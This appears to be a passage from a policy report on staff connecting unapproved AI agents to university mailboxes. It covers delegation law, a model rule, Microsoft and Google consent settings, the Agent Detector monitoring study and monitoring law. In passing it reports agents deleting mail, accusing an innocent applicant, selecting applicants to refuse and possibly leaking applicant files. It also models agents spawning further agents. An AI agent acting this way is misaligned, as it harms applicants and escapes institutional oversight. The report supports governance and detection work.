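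A ban on every agent is harder to defend, because people connect agents to get through their work and would still have that work to do after a ban. Institutions can instead offer an approved alternative, as SMU does with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The evidence that this keeps people away from other tools is mixed. *AI at Work in Higher Education* (2026), from AIR, one of the survey's partners, reports that 56% of respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution didn't provide, although only 10% worked at institutions that provided none of the tools they wanted.

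If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 46% of respondents used outside tools even though their institution offered something they wanted. They may have had good reasons, since a chatbot that summarises a pasted document cannot replace an agent that sorts the inbox overnight. Approving only the chatbot does not reduce the demand for agents.

Another approach is to promise not to punish people who come forward. The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting pilots and air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported themselves. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, presumably because controllers had previously kept quiet about their mistakes.

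Alongside its amnesty, the Danish law made it an offence not to report. Such a penalty matters in offices too, where an unreported agent is much harder to spot than two aircraft flying too close together. Lives don't depend on most work mailboxes, as they do on air traffic control. But most employees in the global study avoided revealing their use of AI, and an institution that wants to know about agents has to give those people a reason to mention them.

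An institution will therefore probably do best to ban unapproved agents from anything that isn't public, provide at least one useful approved agent, and offer an amnesty to staff who own up promptly. Staff tend to hide their agents if there is only a ban, and an amnesty alone would leave the applicants' files with whichever company the officer chose.

### Whether permission to read includes permission to delegate

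An officer accused of breaking such a rule might reply that they were allowed to read the mail and only used software to do it. Everyone reads email with software, and some ordinary mail apps also process messages on another company's servers.

Pattison and colleagues offer the best support for this reply. They argue that someone who is entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an agent, provided the agent identifies itself as authorised. The agent exercises the user's entitlement, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. On this view, blocking an agent is like telling people which browser to use. A platform should block agents only to prevent concrete harm, and should use the least restrictive means that work.

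Pattison and colleagues write about consumers with their own accounts, whereas the officer's access comes with the job. In the medical comparison, the officer is like a relative with authority to make decisions for a patient. Such a relative can't usually pass that authority to a company they found online. The officer's authority belongs to the university, so the university should decide whether anyone may delegate it further. Pattison and colleagues also accept the privacy of third parties as a legitimate reason to restrict agents, and an admissions mailbox consists almost entirely of other people's private information.

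Zhang and Xu use economic analysis to compare three ways of allocating control. If a platform can veto any agent, users and makers invest too little in good ones, because the platform might shut them out after they have invested. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, makers invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. They prefer "certified delegation", in which agents that meet published requirements get protected access and the platform can still refuse the rest. The requirements include clear authorisation, an audit trail, limits on data and the ability to revoke access.

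The paper's simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate its effects in any real dispute. The paper also finds more reason for platform control where the risks fall mainly on third parties, as is largely true of a work mailbox. For a university, certified delegation would mean a list of approved agents with published criteria for inclusion. This would give staff some protection from an IT department that refuses every request out of habit.

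The objection about mail apps shows that the principle can't be "no software may read the mail". An approved mail app is different because the university knows about it and has arranged terms with its supplier. The officer's agent could in principle meet the same conditions, but the officer can't meet them on the university's behalf.

Disabled staff have a stronger claim. An employee with severe dyslexia may rely on an agent to read and draft mail, and employers in the United States and Britain must make reasonable adjustments for disabled employees. The employer can't simply point to the ban, but it can often offer a safer tool that does the same job.

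### Amazon v Perplexity after the appeal

The main American lawsuit over agents in user accounts has changed direction since Pattison and colleagues wrote about it in July 2026. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In March, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the assistant had the user's permission but not Amazon's. That ruling was the basis for the idea that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

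On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, threw out the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court treated the assistant as a tool, not a person. On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved doubts about it against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

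Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This seems to help the admissions officer, because if an authorized user is the one accessing the account, nobody seems to have broken in. But the ruling depended on how Comet works. It runs on the user's own machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers never contact Amazon's directly. A hosted agent with app consent, by contrast, contacts the mail service from its maker's computers. The court expressly left open what would happen on different facts, and it didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

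The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon did. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

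In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a database in return for money hadn't committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. A university employee in the US who breaks an AI policy therefore probably hasn't broken the Act either. The university has to rely on the policy and the employment contract, which give it little support if the policy doesn't mention agents. In England a clear ban could matter more, because authorisation under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on whether whoever controls that kind of access has consented to it.

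Permission to read work mail doesn't by itself include permission to let an agent read it. But an institution that has never told its staff this will find it awkward to discipline someone who assumed otherwise.

### A model rule

The following rule is short enough for an admissions officer to read before clicking "connect". A university would need to adapt it to local employment law.

| Clause | Failure it addresses |
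|---|---|
| 1. This rule covers any software that can read, send, change or delete university information by itself, whoever pays for it and wherever it runs. | Purchasing rules miss private subscriptions, and device bans miss hosted agents. |
| 2. Staff may give an agent non-public university information only if the university's list names the agent, the edition, the way of connecting and the class of data. | Users can't judge a product's controls, and approval of "ChatGPT" can seem to cover a private plan. |
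| 3. Staff must not let an agent use their university login. | The log shows only the officer's name, and bots that share a computer can share its sign-ins. |
| 4. An agent may not delete anything, or send anything outside the university, unless the list allows it. Decisions about people are for staff to make. | An agent deleted Yue's mail, and the officer's agent accused an innocent applicant and chose 60 people to refuse. |
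| 5. Staff who need something that is not on the list can ask for an exception. The university answers within ten working days, or two if the request concerns a disability. Each exception has a named owner and an end date. | Slow refusals encourage people to hide agents, and forgotten exceptions can last for years. |
| 6. If an agent may have exposed, sent or deleted something wrongly, staff must disconnect it, keep its history and tell the security team the same day. The university will not discipline anyone for a connection they report before it is found, unless they used the data for their own purposes. Hiding one is misconduct. | A frightened officer deletes the channel, which may be the only record of what the agent did, and the university learns of the breach months later. |
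| 7. Before leaving or changing jobs, staff must disconnect every agent, hand over any records the university has to keep and delete other copies. The university cancels remaining access on the last day. | An agent can keep working after its user has moved on, and its supplier can keep copies after the user disconnects it. |

If the list contains no agent that may handle a mailbox, clause 2 is a ban, and the university should say so instead of inviting staff to look for an option that doesn't exist.

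Clause 4 removes powers from the agent instead of requiring the officer to approve each use, because people who approve many requests stop reading them. Some staff will find this irritating, and an officer who sends 50 routine acknowledgements a day could reasonably ask for an exception for one fixed template.

The promise in clause 6 binds only the university, so an applicant can still sue and a regulator can still investigate. The university can suspend the officer's access until the problem is fixed, as Wharton suggests, without treating this as a punishment. When the rule takes effect, staff should have perhaps 30 days to declare agents they have already connected, since Helsinki had found installations before it announced its ban. Without this period, staff who connected an agent before the rule existed would be the first to break it.

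Clause 7 is the hardest to check. Wharton wants an agent's access to end automatically when its user loses access, which would close the live connection. But the university cannot search a former employee's private subscription for old copies. It can ask the officer to use the supplier's deletion function and confirm in writing that they have done so, preferably before they leave, while they are still easy to reach.

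## Blocking new connections and finding existing ones

The model rule forbids the officer to connect an unlisted agent, but it works only if the officer reads and obeys it. An administrator can enforce part of it by limiting which applications staff may give access to their accounts. In Microsoft 365 these limits apply only to new connections, so the university must also look for agents that staff have already connected.

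### What Microsoft blocks by default

Microsoft explains that an administrator of Microsoft 365 can let staff approve outside applications themselves or require an administrator to approve each one first. The administrator can also let staff grant only some permissions, or let Microsoft choose them, which is the default for new customers.

Microsoft has made its own default settings much stricter. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that staff would soon be unable to give outside apps access to files and sites by themselves. In October, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (Microsoft, 2025) extended this restriction to mail, calendars, and Teams chats and meetings. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) added eight more permissions to the restriction, covering contacts, tasks and the people a user deals with most. Each change took about two months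 to reach everyone.

At a university that lets Microsoft manage its app consent policy, the officer's click on "connect" would therefore now fail. Muse, Grok Bot and dots came out after Microsoft had stopped staff from granting apps access to mail and shared files. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, a post on an administrator's blog, lists all 36 permissions that staff can no longer grant. Permission to send mail is not among them, so an app that asked only for that could apparently still connect with the officer's approval alone.

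The changes don't affect institutions that have set their own consent policy, and they leave earlier approvals in place. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* gives the example of Doodle, a service for finding meeting times. New users can't connect it to their calendars without an administrator's approval, but existing users can keep using it.

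An old approval may cover more than the officer expected. It applies to an application and a list of permissions, however the application uses them. If the officer connected a chatbot to their mailbox in 2024 and the chatbot's maker later added an agent to the same application, the agent might not need a new approval.

Microsoft also exempts six popular mail apps: Apple Mail, Thunderbird, eM Client, Spark Email (unrelated to Google's Gemini Spark) and two for Android. An administrator can switch this exemption off.

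Administrators should be careful with the application identifiers that Microsoft publishes for these six apps, because the current ones look like dummy values. Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), from a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft replaced all six identifiers in August. The first new one also appears elsewhere in the documentation as a sample identifier for something else. The site's machine-written summary still advises administrators to compare their settings with the new identifiers.

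Microsoft's general help page on user consent contradicts this. It still says that by default users can give an app access to their mailbox, and Microsoft's training module *Implement and configure consent settings* repeats the claim. The help page is probably out of date. It is dated 15 June 2025, two days before the first announcement, and Entra Diff's *Configure How Users Consent to Applications* (2026) shows that an edit in August 2026 changed only capitalization and an image description.

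Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, which lists each blocked permission, is a better guide to the current default. The older description can still apply to institutions that chose the older setting, so administrators need to check which one their institution uses.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) notes that the first change also stopped staff from connecting ChatGPT to their work files, and that a cynic might conclude Microsoft wanted to reserve those files for its own Copilot. That may be partly true, but the block benefits the applicants whatever Microsoft's motives were.

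### What Google leaves to the administrator

Google Workspace is more open by default. According to Google, staff can sign in to any outside app unless an administrator changes the setting, and the app can ask for any data the institution hasn't restricted. The administrator can allow only apps that ask for no more than a user's name, email address and picture, or block every app until the institution has reviewed it.

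An administrator can also mark a whole service, such as Gmail or Drive, as *restricted*, and give each app one of four levels of access.

| Level | What the app can reach |
|---|---|
| Trusted | All services, including restricted ones |
| Specific Google data | Only the kinds of data the administrator has listed for it |
| Limited | Only unrestricted services |
| Blocked | No Google data |

If the university restricts Gmail and Drive, the officer can connect an agent to them only if an administrator has marked the agent as trusted or listed the data it may use. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can choose to restrict only the permissions Google considers high-risk, such as reading a whole mailbox. Staff could then still give an app access to a single file they pick. Settings can differ between departments, so a university could block agents in admissions and let a research group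 experiment with them.

Google warns that when an administrator restricts a service, apps already in use stop working unless the administrator has trusted them, and their tokens are revoked. This closes old connections that Microsoft's changes would have left open, but a university that restricts a service without warning staff will also break tools they depend on.

Google gives administrators a list of "accessed apps", apps that have used the institution's data, with the number of people using each one and the services it has requested access to. Details typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, so an agent could read all 400 applications before it showed up on the list.

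Settings for outside apps may not block Google's own apps, because Google trusts most of them by default. A university that wants to keep Gemini Spark away from work accounts should check separately whether it is blocked.

Neither company's consent settings apply to an agent that works in a signed-in browser, reads files already on a laptop, or handles work mail forwarded to a private account. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* also notes that Microsoft products have other systems for granting access, so software may still be able to read the mail even if the list of consents shows nothing suspicious.

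### Reviewing existing connections

A review should start with a list of every app that staff have already approved and what each one can do. Administrators can download Google's list of accessed apps as a spreadsheet. For Microsoft 365, Office 365 for IT Pros recommends a script that reports every approval except harmless ones, such as permission to read a user's own profile. If the university finds 90 apps and 11 of them can read mail or shared files, it should look at those 11 first.

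The university next has to find the people who connected the apps. Microsoft shows which users approved an app, but Google's list shows only the number of users, so finding their names may mean searching the logs. The university then has to ask each person what the app does, because a name like "ChatGPT" doesn't show whether they connected a chatbot or an agent. Staff may not remember, but Microsoft's *Edit or revoke application permissions in the My Apps portal* explains how they can look up and remove their own approvals. An amnesty would make them more willing to do so.

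The university then approves or revokes each app's connection. If an agent may have leaked something, the university should save the approval record and ask the officer to keep the agent's history before revoking the connection. If the agent is still posting applicants' details, the university should stop it first. In Microsoft 365, administrators can see individual users' approvals in the ordinary management pages but need a script or a programming tool to revoke them.

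The officer can reconnect the agent after its approval is revoked, so the last step, restricting new approvals, should follow immediately. A university on Microsoft 365 could restrict them on the first day, since this doesn't affect existing connections. On Google Workspace, restricting first could cut off an app that a disabled colleague relies on before anyone has asked about it.

The university also needs to give staff a way to ask for an app. In Microsoft 365, blocked users have no option to request one until an administrator sets up this process.

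### Finding agents on laptops

An agent that reads files already on a laptop doesn't appear in a list of approved apps. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find such agents on the Windows laptops an institution manages. It checks each laptop every hour, and each check takes about 0.15 seconds. It never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

Behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many ordinary programming tools. Canale and Soulis illustrate the difficulty with what they call *behavioural twins*, such as a program that contacts an AI service and runs commands, and a copy of it that contacts an ordinary library of software instead. The two behave identically apart from the service they contact, so a detector that considers only behaviour must either miss the agent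 or flag the harmless copy.

Agent Detector first looks for programs connected to AI services. It has a catalogue of 39 known AI tools and 184 entries for the internet addresses of AI services. When it finds a connected program, it checks whether the program has also started a command shell, which software uses to run commands. A program that does both is probably an agent, whereas one that only contacts the service could be a chatbot. Agent Detector also looks for traces in settings, installed software and records of recent use.

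Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on a single laptop with 12 synthetic agents, which were small programs that imitated what a real agent does on a computer. Most of these agents contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so no model answered. The test also used nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary programming jobs. They ran everything five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table counts what each detector flagged in most of the five runs.

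| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for all programs | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The list of names could not find the synthetic agents because none of them was a known product, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop.

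The perfect score makes Agent Detector look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis admit. It found two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when they repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also corrected earlier versions that had failed on some of the same cases. With so few agents, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of 74% for agents like these.

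The scans also came within seconds of each agent starting, when an agent is easiest to see. To find out what happens later, Canale and Soulis scanned an agent 40 times at random moments while it worked on and off for about seven minutes. It had an open connection during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15.

Suppose each hourly scan independently had the same 15-in-40 chance of finding an agent that worked in this pattern. Agent Detector would then miss an agent that worked throughout an eight-hour day about 2% of the time, and one that worked for only an hour about 62% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because some connections can be identified only in their first few minutes.

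Agent Detector also missed all three agents in separate tests of its known limits, and its makers don't expect it to catch someone determined to hide an agent. OpenClaw, which several universities have banned by name, wasn't in the catalogue, so only the general rules could have found it.

Agent Detector does not cover personal agents that run on their maker's servers. If the officer had connected Muse through the consent screen, the university could find it in the mail provider's list of apps but not by scanning the laptop. A scan could find an agent that is installed on the laptop and reads only local files, but the mail provider's list would not include it. An institution concerned about both kinds of agent needs to scan laptops and check the list.

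### Agents that leave more agents behind

Canale and Soulis argue that finding unapproved agents will become more urgent, because agents create new software as they work. They may leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, and some of these are agents too. The paper's growth model calculates the stock of such items, X, from one month to the next:

X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X this month + ρA

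Here A is the number of staff with unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of items each of these staff members creates a month. A fraction δ of existing items disappears each month, because the institution removes them or people abandon them. A fraction φ of items are agents, and each agent creates σ new items a month without human help. If σφ is greater than δ, agents create items faster than items disappear, and the number of items grows exponentially.

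Suppose 100 staff start with no items and each create one every two months, which makes 50 new items a month. A tenth of the existing items disappear each month, and a fifth of the items are agents. These numbers are invented.

| New items each agentic item creates per month (σ) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 359 | 460 | 499 |
| 0.25 | 460 | 708 | 954 |
| 0.75 | 796 | 2,225 | 17,679 |

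In the first two rows, the stock levels off at 500 and 1,000. In the last row, existing items create new ones equal to 15% of the stock every month while only 10% disappears, so the stock keeps growing. If the university doubled the share that disappears to 20%, the last row would also level off at 1,000, still twice the level if items had never created new ones. This is why Canale and Soulis say detection is necessary but not sufficient.

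The model assumes that nothing else slows the growth, but in reality staff would run out of budget and useful things to automate. More importantly, nobody seems to have measured σ. Canale and Soulis don't claim that any institution has reached the point of exponential growth. The argument also fits programmers much better than admissions officers, because an agent that sorts mail probably leaves few scripts behind.

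### Informing or blocking

When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice but doesn't stop the agent. It repeats the notice after every scan until the agent is gone. Its makers removed the sentence about users' responsibility from this notice.

Canale and Soulis give several reasons for this. Blocking agents that an institution can't see clearly may push staff towards private devices, where it sees even less. Most people who use unapproved agents mean well, and many don't know that a policy exists, so telling them about it may be the most effective control. Institutions also already have other tools that can block software. Canale and Soulis also cite a model of employees bringing their own AI, in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline measures did.

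Informing staff is also fairer than monitoring them without telling them. Canale and Soulis contrast their notice with Microsoft's guidance on its own discovery of local agents, which says that "end users are not notified or affected". A silent scan gives the university a list of agents, but the officer never learns what they should change. Still, people could easily start dismissing an hourly notice without reading it. The study didn't test whether anyone who saw the notice stopped using an agent.

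Blocking is better where one mistake would do serious harm. If Agent Detector finds an agent an hour after it started, the agent may already have sent the 400 applications to its maker, and a notice can't undo that. A block at the consent screen stops the agent before it has read anything, even if the officer ignores the university's policies.

An institution could sensibly block new connections to mail and shared files in admissions, human resources and student health, but rely on notices for programmers who work with public code. If it also offered an approved agent, staff in the blocked departments would have less reason to move to private devices.

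### What the law allows an institution to monitor

Searching for agents also involves monitoring staff, which requires a legal basis under the EU's GDPR. Canale and Soulis suggest the employer's legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure, but public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when performing their tasks, so a public university would need another basis. Consent is rarely valid because employees often can't freely refuse their employer. For the same reason, a click on the notice shows only that the university informed staff, not that they consented.

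The university must tell staff what it collects and collect no more than it needs. Even if a monitoring tool reads no content, its hourly records of an active agent gradually show when a person works with it. The university should therefore decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the university must assess its impact before starting. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that a scanner on every laptop needs such an assessment.

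French labour law adds further conditions. An employer may not collect personal information about an employee with a device it hasn't told them about beforehand. Where there are at least 50 employees, it must also inform and consult the works council, the body that represents staff, before it introduces a way of monitoring their activity. Any restriction on employees' rights must be justified by the task and proportionate to its aim. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether something less intrusive would do. (Most staff at French public universities are officials, who come under separate rules.)

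These rules affect how an institution can use Agent Detector's silent mode, which scans laptops without showing the notice. Canale and Soulis recommend starting in this mode to count false alarms before interrupting anyone. A private employer in France could still run this trial, but would have to tell staff about the scans first.

In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination on some matters, which goes further than being consulted, according to Employment Law Worldview. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled in a case about an employer that had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT. Staff who wanted to use it had to get a private account at their own expense, according to Littler, a law firm. The works council argued that this violated its rights.

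The court disagreed. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) lists among the court's main reasons that the employer hadn't installed ChatGPT on its devices and that staff used their own accounts. Bird & Bird adds that the court saw no risk of surveillance, because staff used it voluntarily and only in the browser. HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024) interprets the ruling as applying only if the employer doesn't monitor the use.

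This ruling would therefore be of little help to an employer that scans laptops for agents. The scanner is a technical device for monitoring staff, and co-determination covers such devices, so the employer would very likely need the works council's agreement. The ruling also gives an employer less support when an agent is connected to a work mailbox, because the employer's own mail system may record each time the agent accesses it. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a court of first instance.

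The ruling gives German employers a somewhat perverse incentive to let staff use private accounts without monitoring them. Employers who do this may avoid negotiating with the works council, but they also learn nothing about where company data goes.

### What the university could have prevented

The university's burden of proof under the GDPR is much harder to meet if an available setting would have stopped the agent.

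If the university uses Google Workspace and never changed the default, it would have to justify leaving Gmail and Drive open to outside apps. It might argue that researchers depend on dozens of them. That argument would be far more convincing if a record showed that someone had considered the question before the leak.

A university that had replaced Microsoft's default with a looser policy would be even harder to defend, because keeping the default would have protected the applicants. If the agent gained access through an approval from 2024, the university could say that Microsoft's changes didn't apply to that approval. But Microsoft told administrators that existing approvals would continue, and advised them to review the apps already in use.

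Monitoring law gives the university little excuse for leaving the consent screen open. An administrator can require approval for new apps without watching anyone.

The university has a much stronger case if the officer's agent worked through a signed-in browser, because consent settings would have made no difference there. It would still have to explain why one officer could open all 400 files and what it had told staff about agents. Its case would be stronger still if it had blocked the agent and the officer had then copied the files to a private laptop.

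A court would probably not blame a university merely for failing to run Agent Detector, which is new and has been tested on one computer. But if the university ran it and ignored a log showing an unapproved agent on the officer's laptop every week since September, it could hardly call a leak in January unforeseeable. Not looking for agents would be little safer, since the university would then struggle to show that its security was adequate.
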